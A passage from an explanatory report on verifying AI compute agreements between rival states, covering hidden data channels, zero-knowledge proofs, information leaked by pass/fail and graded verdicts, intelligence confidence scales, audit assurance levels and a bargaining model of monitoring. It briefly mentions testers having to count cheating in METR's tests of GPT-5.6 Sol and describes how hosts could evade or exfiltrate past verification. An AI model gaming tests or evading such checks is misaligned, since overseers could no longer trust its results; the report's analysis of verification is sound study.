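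The computers also hold the host's model weights and customer data, and the verifier controls one of them, so Cankaya thinks that a leak of even a few bits from them could matter. He would tolerate much larger hidden channels out of the host's own servers, where the danger is that the host smuggles out the results of an undeclared run. Cankaya is the lead author of *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which estimates that if reruns are slightly inexact, a cluster of 200,000 chips could hide up to 40 megabits per second in its ordinary answers to users, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The estimate assumes the worst case, and exact reruns would largely close the channel.

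### Which parts exist

Nobody has assembled the whole system, and its pieces are at very different stages of development. Cankaya asked that an online explainer, *If you can't trust then verify*, stress that the system is a proposal and that many pieces need extensive work.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Stock exchanges and telecom companies use commercial taps | A commercial tap that also computes hashes (Cankaya knows of none) |
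| Gateway that lets both sides watch the taps | A software simulation at about 39 megabits per second | A hardware demonstration; a single fast link carries 100,000 megabits per second |
| Exact reruns | A demonstration on a model with 4 billion parameters | An efficient version for the largest models |
| Isolated evaluation environment | Systems for inspecting warheads that release only a go/no-go result | The version with three computers, and a secure way to install and power it |
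| Zero-knowledge proofs | A proof for one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, in 803 seconds on one chip | Proofs that reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips |

Cankaya would replace the evaluation environment with zero-knowledge proofs if they improve, because the verifier's equipment would then never touch the host's data. Proofs are slow, but checking only a random sample of requests makes this less of a problem. He calculates that 100 chips out of a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, at most 0.028% of that day's requests would be non-compliant, with 95% confidence. This calculation is for a small model, and a model a hundred times larger would need about ten times as many chips. Common proof systems also require the host to publish the model's architecture, which a leading AI company would be reluctant to do.

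A simpler arrangement has already worked between organizations that trust each other somewhat. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, reports a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. All the parties could inspect the code, which then ran on private data from several of them. The demonstration used confidential computing, a commercial technology in which a chip shields a computation from the owner of the machine. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but wouldn't rely on it against a determined American or Chinese effort to break in. He adds that the verifier may also have secrets. A test for knowledge of biological weapons contains some of that knowledge, and a host that knew the test questions could train its model to pass.

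### Counting what a verdict gives away

Even a perfect barrier lets the verdict through, and the verdict is information. Information theory measures it in bits. One bit is what someone learns from a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely beforehand, and no yes-or-no answer can carry more than that on average. If the recipient already expected one of the answers, it learns less. With q for the probability of a pass, the average is:

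−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

In the earlier example, a rival expected the certifier to pass 780 of every 1,000 hosts, so q is 78% and the verdict gives the rival 0.76 bits of information on average. A pass gives only 0.36 bits because the rival already thought it likely, while a fail gives 2.18.

With a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, about 0.44 of the 0.76 bits concern whether the host broke the limit, which is what the host agreed to reveal. The other 0.32 bits are noise from the certifier's mistakes, which is harmless if the mistakes are random. But if false alarms are more common with a certain kind of work, a false fail suggests that the host is doing that work.

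A certifier that can also decline to answer has three possible outputs, which raises the maximum disclosure to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If it declines 5% of the time and otherwise behaves as in the example, the report carries about 1.0 bit on average instead of 0.76. Leaving the third option off the form doesn't prevent this, because recipients will notice if no verdict arrives.

Pass/fail reports reveal too little to let a rival steal a model. Twenty of them over ten years carry at most 20 bits, while a one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion. A report that also identifies evidence reveals much more than a yes or no. In Cankaya's design, a report of a violation points to the suspicious hashes, and picking out one hash among a million takes about 20 bits, as many as all twenty pass/fail reports combined. Whether a host should have to release more after a red light is a question for the rules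 on unclear results.

The verifier's computer could also leak information through deliberate errors. It might give a wrong result whenever some secret bit was a 1, so that the comparison failed and produced no output. Cankaya estimates the leak at one bit per deliberate fault and suggests that the two sides agree on how many faults to tolerate. That estimate may be too low if the verifier can see which comparison failed, because choosing which one of 1,000 comparisons to spoil could convey about 10 bits. Releasing one result for a whole batch of comparisons would reduce the leak to one bit per batch.

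### Finding a secret by moving the threshold

Zero-knowledge proofs and information barriers protect the evidence behind an answer, but they don't stop a recipient from learning a secret by asking a series of questions. Suppose the host has completed a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the rival knows only that it used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁹. If the rival can ask whether the run exceeded a threshold, and can choose a new threshold each time, its best strategy is to halve the remaining range on a logarithmic scale with every question.

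| Question | Did the run exceed | Answer | The run used between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁷ | No | 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ |
| 2 | 10²⁶ | Yes | 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 3.16 × 10²⁶ | No | 1.00 and 3.16 × 10²⁶ |
| 4 | 1.78 × 10²⁶ | Yes | 1.78 and 3.16 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 | 2.37 × 10²⁶ | Yes | 2.37 and 3.16 × 10²⁶ |
| 6 | 2.74 × 10²⁶ | Yes | 2.74 and 3.16 × 10²⁶ |
| 7 | 2.94 × 10²⁶ | Yes | 2.94 and 3.16 × 10²⁶ |

The original range spans a factor of 10,000. Seven halvings divide it into 128 equal steps on a logarithmic scale, and the top of each step is 10^(4/128), or about 1.075, times the bottom. After seven answers, the rival therefore knows the size of the run to within about 7.5%.

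Certifier errors would slow this search. At the error rates in the example, each answer carries at most about 0.62 bits, so the rival would need a dozen or more questions to learn as much, which is still few enough to worry a host.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a system for auditing private files that faces the same problem. An AI model inside a secure enclave reads the files and answers an outsider's questions with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and a filter blocks any other output. Rowstron notes that an outsider could still extract a secret key by asking about one bit at a time, so the owner of the files limits the number of questions per session. With four possible answers, each reply reveals at most 2 bits, so a session of 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits, too few for a 256-bit key. But four sessions could reveal 320 bits, so an owner worried about a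 key would need a limit across all sessions.

Rowstron's prototype audited the code behind 21 computer science papers. When the outsider had the wrong paper, the system correctly answered in all 21 cases that the code did not match it. But 18 answers to vaguer questions, such as whether the code looked complete and tested, changed between the two rounds although the code was the same. This suggests that an AI inspector should get precise claims to check. The experiment tested the questioning but not the secrecy, because Rowstron simulated the enclave and the system sent the code it read to an outside AI company's model.

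### Rules that keep the count low

The search works only if the rival can choose the thresholds. If the agreement sets a single threshold, the rival learns only which side of it a run falls on, however many times it asks about that run. Marleau's procedure for warheads already works like this. Inspectors set two alarms on a counter to the agreed lowest and highest acceptable counts, and never see the count itself. If they could adjust the alarms between measurements, they could find the count by the same halving method.

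The threshold for past records also has to stay fixed. Cankaya counts it as a strength of his system that verifiers can recheck stored records with better software, so a cheat has to get past future tests as well as current ones. But a verifier that could rerun the check on last year's records with a new threshold would be back to seven questions. Negotiators who lower a cap should therefore apply it only to later runs, and new screening software should count as a new question that the host must approve. If several agreements with different caps covered the same host, their combined verdicts would bracket its largest run, even if none of them changed its threshold.

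The date of the report should also be set in advance. If the certifier can publish on any day within a month, the choice of day can carry up to log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits, several times as much as the verdict. A long delay might mean the inspectors found something odd, or the host had a lot of computing to inspect. Rowstron suggests the same remedy on a smaller scale, making every answer take the same time, such as 20 minutes, though the prototype doesn't do this.

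A limit on the number of questions has to cover everyone who asks, combined. If the rival and two of its allies could each submit three questions about the same run, they could pool the nine answers, two more than the search needs. Bundling claims also reduces what a report can reveal, since separate verdicts on five claims carry up to 5 bits and one verdict on all five carries at most 1. But a fail then doesn't tell the recipient which claim failed, and the difference between a late declaration and a secret training run could matter a great deal to a frightened government.

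### Why a single bit can do harm

Bits measure how far a message narrows the possibilities, but not how much the remaining possibilities matter, which depends on what the recipient already knows.

Suppose the rival has used the seven yes-or-no answers in the table to narrow the size of the run to between 2.94 and 3.16 × 10²⁶ operations. That range alone indicates roughly how ambitious the project is. The rival also knows from satellite images and chip sales that the site holds about 100,000 chips, and it estimates that each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second (both figures are invented). The run would then take between 85 and 92 days. If the site's power use jumped on 1 March, which anyone could observe, a would-be saboteur could work out that the run will finish between 25 May and 1 June.

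Even one answer under a fixed threshold can reveal something to a rival who has other data. For example, a rival might know from power data that a site was busy for six months, but not whether the host was training a large model there or serving customers. A pass on the claim that no run exceeded the cap makes the large model much less likely. A rival without the power data would learn nothing about that site from the same pass.

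According to the War on the Rocks article, a series of verdicts may show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and records of chip outages may show how reliable a country's computing supply is. Hiring, publications and supply chains add further clues. The article proposes that a monitoring system should be "filterable", meaning that the host can separate the compliance result from everything else and can check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The author calls it a conjecture that anyone could achieve this against a government. Filtering also controls only what passes through the inspection, so a rival could still combine a properly filtered verdict with its own satellite images.

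The process of reaching a verdict also leaks information. The War on the Rocks agreement requires the host to declare large runs in advance, and a declaration reveals more than any verdict that later confirms it. In Cankaya's design, the host may choose to publish labels for its hashes, such as "prompt completion" or "file download", and a rival could add these up to estimate how busy the data center is and what it is doing. Even unlabeled hashes could show how much traffic there is, unless the taps send them at a constant rate. A host would have good reason to let only the certifier see the declarations, labels and hashes.

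The host cannot take back a verdict once it is issued. A rival can store every report and reanalyze them later with better AI, so the host has to consider what the rival might infer in ten years. To find out part of the answer before signing, the host could give its own analysts a decade of simulated verdicts along with everything outsiders can already see. If the analysts can work out when the next big training run will finish, the agreement needs fewer reports or a looser threshold.

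## What do graded confidence statements add, and how are they misread?

A pass/fail verdict reveals little, partly because it leaves out how sure the certifier is. A graded statement includes this, but a certifier can be sure in two senses. It can think the claim is very likely to be true, or it can think it has good evidence for its estimate of that chance. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and someone who has never seen it might both put the chance of heads at 50%, but only the second person would change that estimate much after ten heads in a row. Intelligence analysts call the chance that a statement is true its likelihood, and they call how sound their basis for that estimate is their confidence.

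### One probability, two sensible responses

Suppose the certifier in the reference case estimates an 80% chance that the host made no undeclared run above the threshold (all figures are invented). It could have reached that estimate in different ways.

A certifier might have low confidence in its 80% estimate because its inspectors have not yet visited a data center with an eleven-day gap in its log. The inspectors think there is an 80% chance that a visit will explain the gap, which would raise their estimate to 95%, and a 20% chance that it won't, which would lower it to 20%. The weighted average of those outcomes is the 80% they report today. A rival should wait for the visit and press the host to allow it.

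Alternatively, the certifier might have high confidence in its estimate. The inspectors have seen every site and measured in trials how often their sensors miss a disguised run. The remaining 20% chance of a violation comes from that error rate, and further visits would not reduce it. A rival gains nothing by waiting, so it has to decide whether to accept that risk or negotiate for better sensors.

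So a high-confidence statement can be the more dangerous of the two. A rival that would attack rather than accept a 10% risk has a reason to wait while the visit is pending, but not once the inspectors have finished. A rival that can tolerate a 30% risk should feel safer with the high-confidence statement, because the low-confidence estimate may still get much worse.

The 80% also depends on how likely the certifier thought a violation was before it inspected. In the earlier example where half of all violations would happen out of the certifier's sight, a rival that began with a 20% chance of violation should be about 87% sure of compliance after a pass. A certifier that began with 5% would report 97% from the same findings. If the rival adopts the 97%, it adopts the certifier's prior opinion of the host along with the evidence. To avoid this, the certifier could report only the strength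 of the evidence, for example that a compliant host is 1.7 times as likely as a violator to produce these findings. Each recipient could then apply that ratio to its own prior. With every site in scope, the ratio in the same example would be 9.5, and the prior would matter much less. But a ratio is harder to explain to a minister than a percentage, and the certifier can only calculate it if it knows its error rates.

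### The vocabulary of US intelligence

The best-known scale for likelihood comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. Its Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), gives analysts two sets of seven terms and discourages mixing terms from the two sets.

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
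| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

A certifier could borrow this scale, but it would fit badly. "Likely compliant" leaves a chance of violation anywhere between 20% and 45%, and a rival might respond very differently to 20% than to 45%. The scale also stops at 99%, so it has no term for the 0.03% chance of violation that a rival would estimate after three passes with independent errors.

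The directive defines confidence less clearly. It says confidence may rest on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analysts' understanding of the topic, but it does not define high, moderate or low. It also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so a certifier following the rule would have to split "probably compliant, low confidence" into two sentences.

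A National Intelligence University paper, written in 2019 and released in 2024, reports that most agencies agreed to use three confidence levels but disagreed about the criteria for each. All of them stressed the quality of sources, and some also weighed the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Senior officials complained that they could not tell what the levels meant, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The Defense Intelligence Agency tried a cleaner system in 1976, with percentages for the judgment and letters for the sources, but dropped it. The likelihood terms may also be little used. A practitioner who has written and edited thousands of assessments said in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used the official framework. He defined his own phrase "quite unlikely" as under 30%, which matches no boundary on the official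 scale.

The university's paper also calls it nonsensical for analysts to say that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow and that they have low confidence in this judgment. Yet CIA director Michael Hayden told President George W. Bush something very similar in 2007, when he briefed him on a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar. Friedman and Zeckhauser recount the episode from Hayden's memoir in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*. Hayden was sure that the reactor belonged to a weapons program, but his analysts could find no other part of such a program, so he could offer the conclusion only with low confidence. Bush replied that his policy required an imminent threat and that the United States would not strike. Israel destroyed the reactor from the air later that year.

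Hayden's statement made sense because his near-certainty came from what he already believed about Syria and his low confidence came from the evidence. It restrained Bush because he had a policy that set a standard of evidence for attacking, and a certifier cannot assume that every recipient has such a policy.

### Three meanings of confidence

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that "confidence" mixes up three things that analysts should report separately:

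- the reliability of the evidence, meaning how far a judgment depends on findings about the case rather than on what the analysts believed beforehand;
- the range of reasonable opinion, meaning how much well-informed people could disagree;
- responsiveness to new information, meaning how much the judgment could change with further work.

The strength of the evidence, the agreement among inspectors and the chance that further inspection would change their judgment can suggest different levels of confidence. A certifier may have almost no evidence about undeclared sites, yet its inspectors may all agree, and another year of visits to the declared sites would not change their minds. A single grade of "moderate" would hide these differences. Disagreement among inspectors can also matter as much as their average estimate. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, the head of the CIA's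 bin Laden team thought there was a 95% chance that he was there, while the agency's deputy director said 60%. President Obama asked why their estimates differed, and learned that the deputy director had grown wary of circumstantial evidence after the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons.

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials notice these distinctions by giving three scenarios to 223 students at the National War College in Washington, most of them American military officers. The students judged a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel after a reported terrorist plot. The scenarios varied at random in the probability that the intelligence was right (60% or 75% in the hostage case) and in each of the three kinds of confidence.

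Probability, disagreement and responsiveness all changed how strongly the officials supported acting, while the effect of the evidence's reliability narrowly missed statistical significance. Responsiveness had its largest effect on their support for waiting. When further work could change the estimate, their support for gathering more information averaged about 5.2 or 5.3 on a seven-point scale, whether or not the analysts agreed. When further work was unlikely to change it, support was 5.0 if the analysts disagreed and 4.3 if they agreed. The drop to 4.3 fits the reference case, where the finished inspection gave a nervous rival less reason to wait. But we can't infer from a survey about a fictional raid how much the wording would matter to a government considering an attack on a nuclear power.

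### Assurance levels for audits of AI companies

A different kind of scale grades how thoroughly the auditor looked. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for independent audits of leading AI companies. The table shortens their examples and gives their January 2026 estimates of when each level would be possible. The last two dates depend on significant investment starting soon.

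| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What it could miss | When possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; testing through a software interface, plus the company's own statements | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Any deliberate concealment; undisclosed systems or runs | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal documents, computing records, staff interviews, models with safeguards removed | The auditors reproduced the company's tests, and it followed its release rules | Long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
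| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, the right to examine anything | Computing records show no undisclosed runs above the agreed threshold | Compromised chips or monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware tests, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The host complied with agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Completely new evasion techniques | Possibly late 2027 |

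The levels apply to the audit, not its result, so an AAL-4 audit could conclude with great assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. The scale includes the definitions that the American directive lacks, so a recipient who sees "AAL-2" knows which kinds of cheating the auditor could not have caught.

In the reference case, the certifier wants to say that the host made no undeclared training run. AAL-2 can't detect undisclosed runs, so a certifier working at that level has almost no basis for the claim, whatever percentage it attaches. The AAL-3 conclusion nearly matches the claim, but Brundage and colleagues caution that a very skeptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. Such a party expects the company to exploit any opportunity to cheat, and a rival tends to see a host the same way. Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 for verifying cooperation between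 the United States and China, and they considered it infeasible in January.

They designed the levels for companies, and a country has more places to hide things. They warn that even an audit of one company can contain "abstraction errors", where it is right about the system it examined but wrong about the company as a whole. A certifier could likewise be right about 38 data centers but wrong about the country.

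Their cost estimates are modest, from $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 audit to several million dollars a year for AAL-3 or AAL-4, but a national program would need many such audits. They also want each finding to list its assumptions and to expire when one of them no longer holds. A certifier's grade could likewise expire when the host connects a new cluster, so that recipients don't keep relying on an outdated grade.

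### How officials respond to numbers and words

Intelligence agencies have often avoided numbers for fear that leaders would act on thin evidence if it came with a precise-looking percentage. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 officials at two American military colleges. Each official read either verbal terms, such as "likely", or the matching percentages, such as 65%, and then rated their support for acting and for waiting.

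The fear that numbers would encourage risky action seems unfounded. In a group of 199 officials who read one scenario about a hostage rescue, average support for the raid was 5.33 out of 7 with words and 4.52 with numbers. Support for waiting until more information arrived was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. The other 208 officials read three scenarios, and their support for acting was only 0.10 lower with numbers, which could easily be chance. Among 1,458 Americans recruited online, numbers lowered support by 0.45. It is less certain that numbers discourage officials from risky action, and Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the extra caution reflects more careful thinking or a dislike of decisions based on numbers.

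In a second experiment, the 208 officials made their own estimates of the chances that various statements about world affairs were true, half using percentages and half using seven verbal terms. Those who used percentages were about 14% less accurate, as measured by the average squared error of their estimates, because they gave more extreme answers than their knowledge justified. The gap shrank to 6–8% when the researchers translated the words into numbers in other ways, and it was not statistically significant among the more accurate half of the officials.

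A certifier's inspectors could pick a term from a fixed scale, and the report could print the range of percentages that the term stands for. This would work only if readers interpreted the numbers reasonably well, and officials tend to be overconfident. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 national security officials from NATO countries and their partners. When they said that a statement had a 90% chance of being true, it was true only about 60% of the time, according to ScienceBlog's *Military Leaders Think They Know More Than They Do*. A certifier's staff could easily have the same habit, and their "90%" would then deserve much less trust than it seems to. Two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' performance, so the problem looks treatable. A certifier could also check its grades against staged violations before anyone relied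 on them.

### The same phrase in Washington and Beijing

A certifier that reported to the United States and China would have to write in two languages. The closest evidence on how readers would interpret its confidence statements comes from research on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that summarizes climate science, which assigns fixed probabilities to everyday words. *Lost in translation* (Harris, Corner and colleagues, 2013) reports two studies of how people in China and the UK interpret the panel's phrases, with materials translated into Chinese. Juanchich (2020), drawing on that research and earlier work, reports that some people take "unlikely" to mean a 5% chance and others 50%.

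Later research by the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues extended the comparison to 25 countries and several languages, and found that people everywhere misread the panel's terms. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that members of the public took "very unlikely" to mean 41% on average, while the panel means less than 10%. Printing the numbers next to the words helped in every country. According to Fordham University, this doubled the share of readers who interpreted the most extreme terms as the panel intended, and made interpretations more similar across languages.

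Misreading of this kind would hurt a compliant host. If a certifier reports that a violation is very unlikely and the reader takes that to mean 41%, the wording alone removes most of the reassurance. Officials would probably do better than the public, as they did in the accuracy test by Friedman and colleagues, but they also face conflicting official scales. "Very unlikely" means 5–20% in American intelligence reports and under 10% in climate reports. The sample sentence for the reference case called compliance "very likely (90–95%)". An American reader who skipped the brackets might apply the directive's range of 80–95% and so allow for a chance of violation as high as 20%, twice the certifier's upper limit of 10%.

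Numerals look the same in both languages, so the two states could agree that the percentages are binding and the words only explain them. This would solve the translation problem but not the problem of trust. The officials in Friedman's experiments were American or came from allied and partner states, so it is unknown whether Chinese officials also become more cautious when they see numbers. A state's leaders, who would hear a summary, might also misread confidence statements differently from its analysts, who would know the scale.

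### "Cannot rule out"

Some statements express uncertainty without grading it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released, had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra as its first model to reach that level.

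OpenAI's August statement worked well as an early warning, since it came 25 days before the firm conclusion and was accompanied by tighter controls. But outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI thought the chance was 5% or 70%, because the wording fit both. The vagueness mattered less inside OpenAI, because the company was both judge and decision-maker and could act cautiously by pausing its own work.

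If a certifier wrote "we cannot rule out an undeclared training run," a rival would have to estimate the probability of such a run and choose its own rule for acting on it. The IAEA's "no assurance" wording on Iran's nuclear program leaves its readers in a similar position. Treating a possible danger as real could also be riskier for a rival than for an AI company. Doing so took OpenAI some weeks of work, but it might lead a rival to launch an attack.

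Readers also learn very little from the phrase, because it is nearly always true. An honest certifier could put it in every report, even those on hosts that had complied perfectly. An ally would learn to skip it, while the rival might quote it as evidence.

The negative wording may make misreading more likely. Michael Smithson, one of the researchers on the 25-country study, found that people misread negatively worded phrases more than other phrases. In ANU's *Does language impact climate scepticism?*, he suggests this is because people often use negatives to soften bad news, as in calling someone "not very kind". By the same logic, a reader might take "cannot rule out" as a diplomatic way of saying "we think they did it".

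A certifier could replace "we cannot rule out an undeclared site" with plainer statements of what it did not examine, how likely it thinks a violation there is, and what would settle the matter. "We did not search for undeclared sites" is just as honest, and it describes a limit of the inspection without casting suspicion on the host.

### What a finer scale gains and costs

Grades can change in small steps, so almost identical findings don't get opposite verdicts, as they can under pass/fail. Grades also suit messy measurements like METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, where the result depended on how the testers counted cheating. A certifier limited to pass/fail would have to choose one way of counting, but with grades it could report that the evidence was weak.

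Graded confidence also gives hosts more reason to cooperate. If a host that already passes opens the last two of its 40 data centers to inspectors, its verdict doesn't change, but its grade might rise from "likely" to "very likely". And if a grade slips from "almost certain" to "very likely", the rival has time to ask questions before the host is close to failing.

However, a slipping grade can cause alarm when nothing is wrong. If the host builds five new data centers, the certifier is less sure of the whole program until inspectors have visited them, so ordinary growth looks like worsening compliance. If the certifier's estimate hovers near a boundary between grades, such as 95%, trivial changes will also keep changing the grade. Officials in Friedman's experiments saw a fixed assessment in each scenario, so we can't infer from the results how a government would respond to a falling one.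 The certifier could change a grade only when the estimate has moved well past the boundary, though that would also delay a real warning.

A scale with more steps also reveals more. A seven-step grade can carry up to 2.8 bits of information, compared with one for a pass/fail verdict, and adding three levels of confidence raises the maximum to 4.4. A rival may learn more from changes in the grade than from the grades themselves. If it knows that the certifier lowers a host's grade for unvisited sites, a drop in June suggests that new chips came online in the spring. The certifier could make such drops less alarming by attaching one of four agreed reasons to each change, such as "new sites awaiting a visit" or "unexplained records". That would add at most two bits, but they might be the most sensitive ones for a host that wants to keep its construction schedule private.

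## What would a detailed confidential report to selected states add, and what would it cost the inspected state?

A certifier that gives reasons for its grades is already providing part of a detailed report. In the reference case, recipients of a detailed report would learn that one data center's log has an eleven-day gap and that the inspectors did not examine the records of two of the 40 declared data centers.

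A recipient with that much detail can check whether the gap matters. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and the data center has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second (all figures are invented). In eleven days the chips could perform about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, too few for a prohibited run unless the host did the rest elsewhere. With 300,000 chips they could perform about 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is enough. But the recipient can do this calculation only if the certifier includes the number of chips, which the host may want to keep secret.

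Detail also helps a recipient tell a technical fault from evasion, because the recipient can compare the report with its own intelligence. Suppose a rival thinks the gap is equally likely to be a broken logger or a hidden run. A fault usually takes everything offline, so the rival's satellites would see a cold site 80% of the time after a fault and 5% of the time during a hidden run. Seeing a cold site should lower its estimate of evasion to 6%, and seeing a warm one should raise it to 83%. A rival that received only a verdict wouldn't know which site or which eleven days to check, and the certifier may have no satellites of its own.

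The recipient can also judge what the certifier did not examine. A rival that knows whether the two unvisited data centers hold 1% or 30% of the host's declared chips can decide whether to press for a visit. It might also notice that a site its spies suspect is missing from the list of forty.

A report this detailed also reveals a lot about the inspected state's program. If it gave the chip count at each of 38 sites to the nearest 10%, and counts could range from 1,000 to 100,000, the table could carry about 210 bits of information, compared with one bit for a verdict. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, the political scientist Jane Vaynman notes that some of this exposure is unavoidable, because an agreement that requires states to reveal where their bases are also gives the other side a list of targets. The locations of large data centers are fairly easy to find, so the inspected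 state loses less by confirming them than by revealing which ones matter most and how often they fail.

### Open enough to reassure, closed enough to be safe

How much detail a host can afford depends on what its rival could do with it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model this choice. A host could secretly develop a weapon, and a rival could attack to prevent it, or respond in some other costly way, such as arming itself. Both would do better with a deal in which the host holds back and the rival makes concessions in return. The model runs in rounds:

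1. The rival attacks, which ends the game, or offers the host a share of whatever they are arguing about.
2. The host decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict.
3. After accepting, the host may secretly try to develop the weapon. An attempt costs k and succeeds within the round with probability λ.
4. The rival receives a signal. If the host has cheated, the signal reveals it with probability τ, which is higher for an open host than for a closed one. If the host has complied, the signal always shows that.

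Each round is worth 1 to the two sides together and counts δ times as much as the one before, so all the rounds together are worth T = 1/(1 − δ). A conflict destroys part of that value. In slightly simplified notation, R and H are what the rival and the host would get from a conflict while the host is open. N is what the host would get once it had the weapon, and C is what it would get if it shut out the monitors, tried to arm and failed.

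The deal has to meet two conditions. Coe and Vaynman call the first the transparency requirement. Monitoring must be good enough that the host would rather comply than cheat:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)](T − R − H) ≥ δλ(N − H) − k

The right side is what the host expects to gain by cheating. On the left, T − R − H is the value the deal saves by avoiding a conflict, which the rival can use to reward the host. The term in square brackets is the chance that the host loses this reward, either because the weapon appears or because the signal exposes the attempt. Better monitoring raises τ and so makes cheating less attractive.

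The other condition is the security requirement. Monitoring must not help the rival so much that the deal falls apart:

1 + δR + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] − k ≤ T

Either side could leave the deal. The rival could use what it has learned to attack in the next round, which is worth δR. The host could shut out the monitors and start arming openly, which is worth the remaining terms except the 1. The 1 is the current round, which the two sides share before either can act. The deal has to give each side at least what it could get by leaving, so these amounts cannot add up to more than T. Openness tends to raise R because inspections can reveal weaknesses and targets.

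If openness didn't raise R, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, even with a host that could arm quickly. But if R rises steeply with τ, the level of openness needed to deter cheating may be too dangerous for the host, in which case no level satisfies both conditions.

To apply this to the three forms of report, suppose δ is 0.99, so that T is 100. An attempt to arm reduces the host's payoff by 1 and has a 30% chance of success per round. A host with the weapon would get 80, and a host that shut out the monitors and failed would get 30. A conflict always destroys 20, and the rival would get 50 if the host had stayed closed. The rival then attacks if there is no deal, and the security requirement becomes R ≤ 56.

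| Form of report | Chance that the rival learns of a violation | Chance needed to deter cheating | Rival's value from a conflict (limit 56) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail verdict | 45% | 58% | 50.5 | Too little reassurance |
| Graded statement | 65% | 61% | 52 | Deal possible |
| Detailed report | 85% | 78% | 60 | Too revealing |

The more detail a report gives a rival state, the higher the chance of detection must be to deter cheating. Detail strengthens the rival's bargaining position, so the rival concedes less and the inspected state has less to lose by cheating.

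Only the graded statement supports a deal here, and that result depends on the numbers chosen. If the host's data centers served only ordinary commercial customers, a detailed report might raise the rival's value to only 54, and it would then also support a deal. If the data centers also ran military systems, and the rival could infer military activity from changes in the grade, a graded statement might raise the rival's value to 57, and none of the three forms would support a deal. The 30% chance of success is also high for this model, which assumes that little happens in one round. A host with a slower program would need less monitoring.

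The model allows for missed violations but not for false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms wouldn't change their results qualitatively, but that deals become harder to sustain as the rate rises, because a host might be punished for complying. A certifier's false alarms accumulate, so a deal that ended at the first fail would eventually collapse even if the host were honest. A recipient that can tell a fail came from a broken logger won't end the deal over it, so the model probably understates the value of detail.

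In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman also show that without a deal, the host stays closed to protect itself in a conflict, not to hide the weapon, since the rival already expects it to arm. Refusing a detailed report is therefore weak evidence of cheating, although American officials took Iraq's resistance to inspectors as a sign of guilt.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could avoid the trade-off by getting all the access it needs and revealing only whether the host complied. Each side would have to believe that the third party was impartial and that the other side had not infiltrated it. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, a neutral certifier that sends the rival a detailed report loses much of the advantage of being neutral.

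The historical evidence also favors limiting detail. In the first talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, but later concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. A later American proposal opened only one missile factory to inspectors, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Agreement followed in 1987.

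This is evidence of what governments thought they would lose from inspections, and they may exaggerate. Soviet leaders had come to suspect that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. A certifier should expect some hosts to describe merely embarrassing details as military secrets.

### When military and civilian uses look the same

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies. Inspectors have to look more closely when a technology's military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones, and they would see more that is unrelated to the inspection when the armed forces and the economy use the technology widely. Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 military technologies by these two properties and compared the attempts to control them.

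| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
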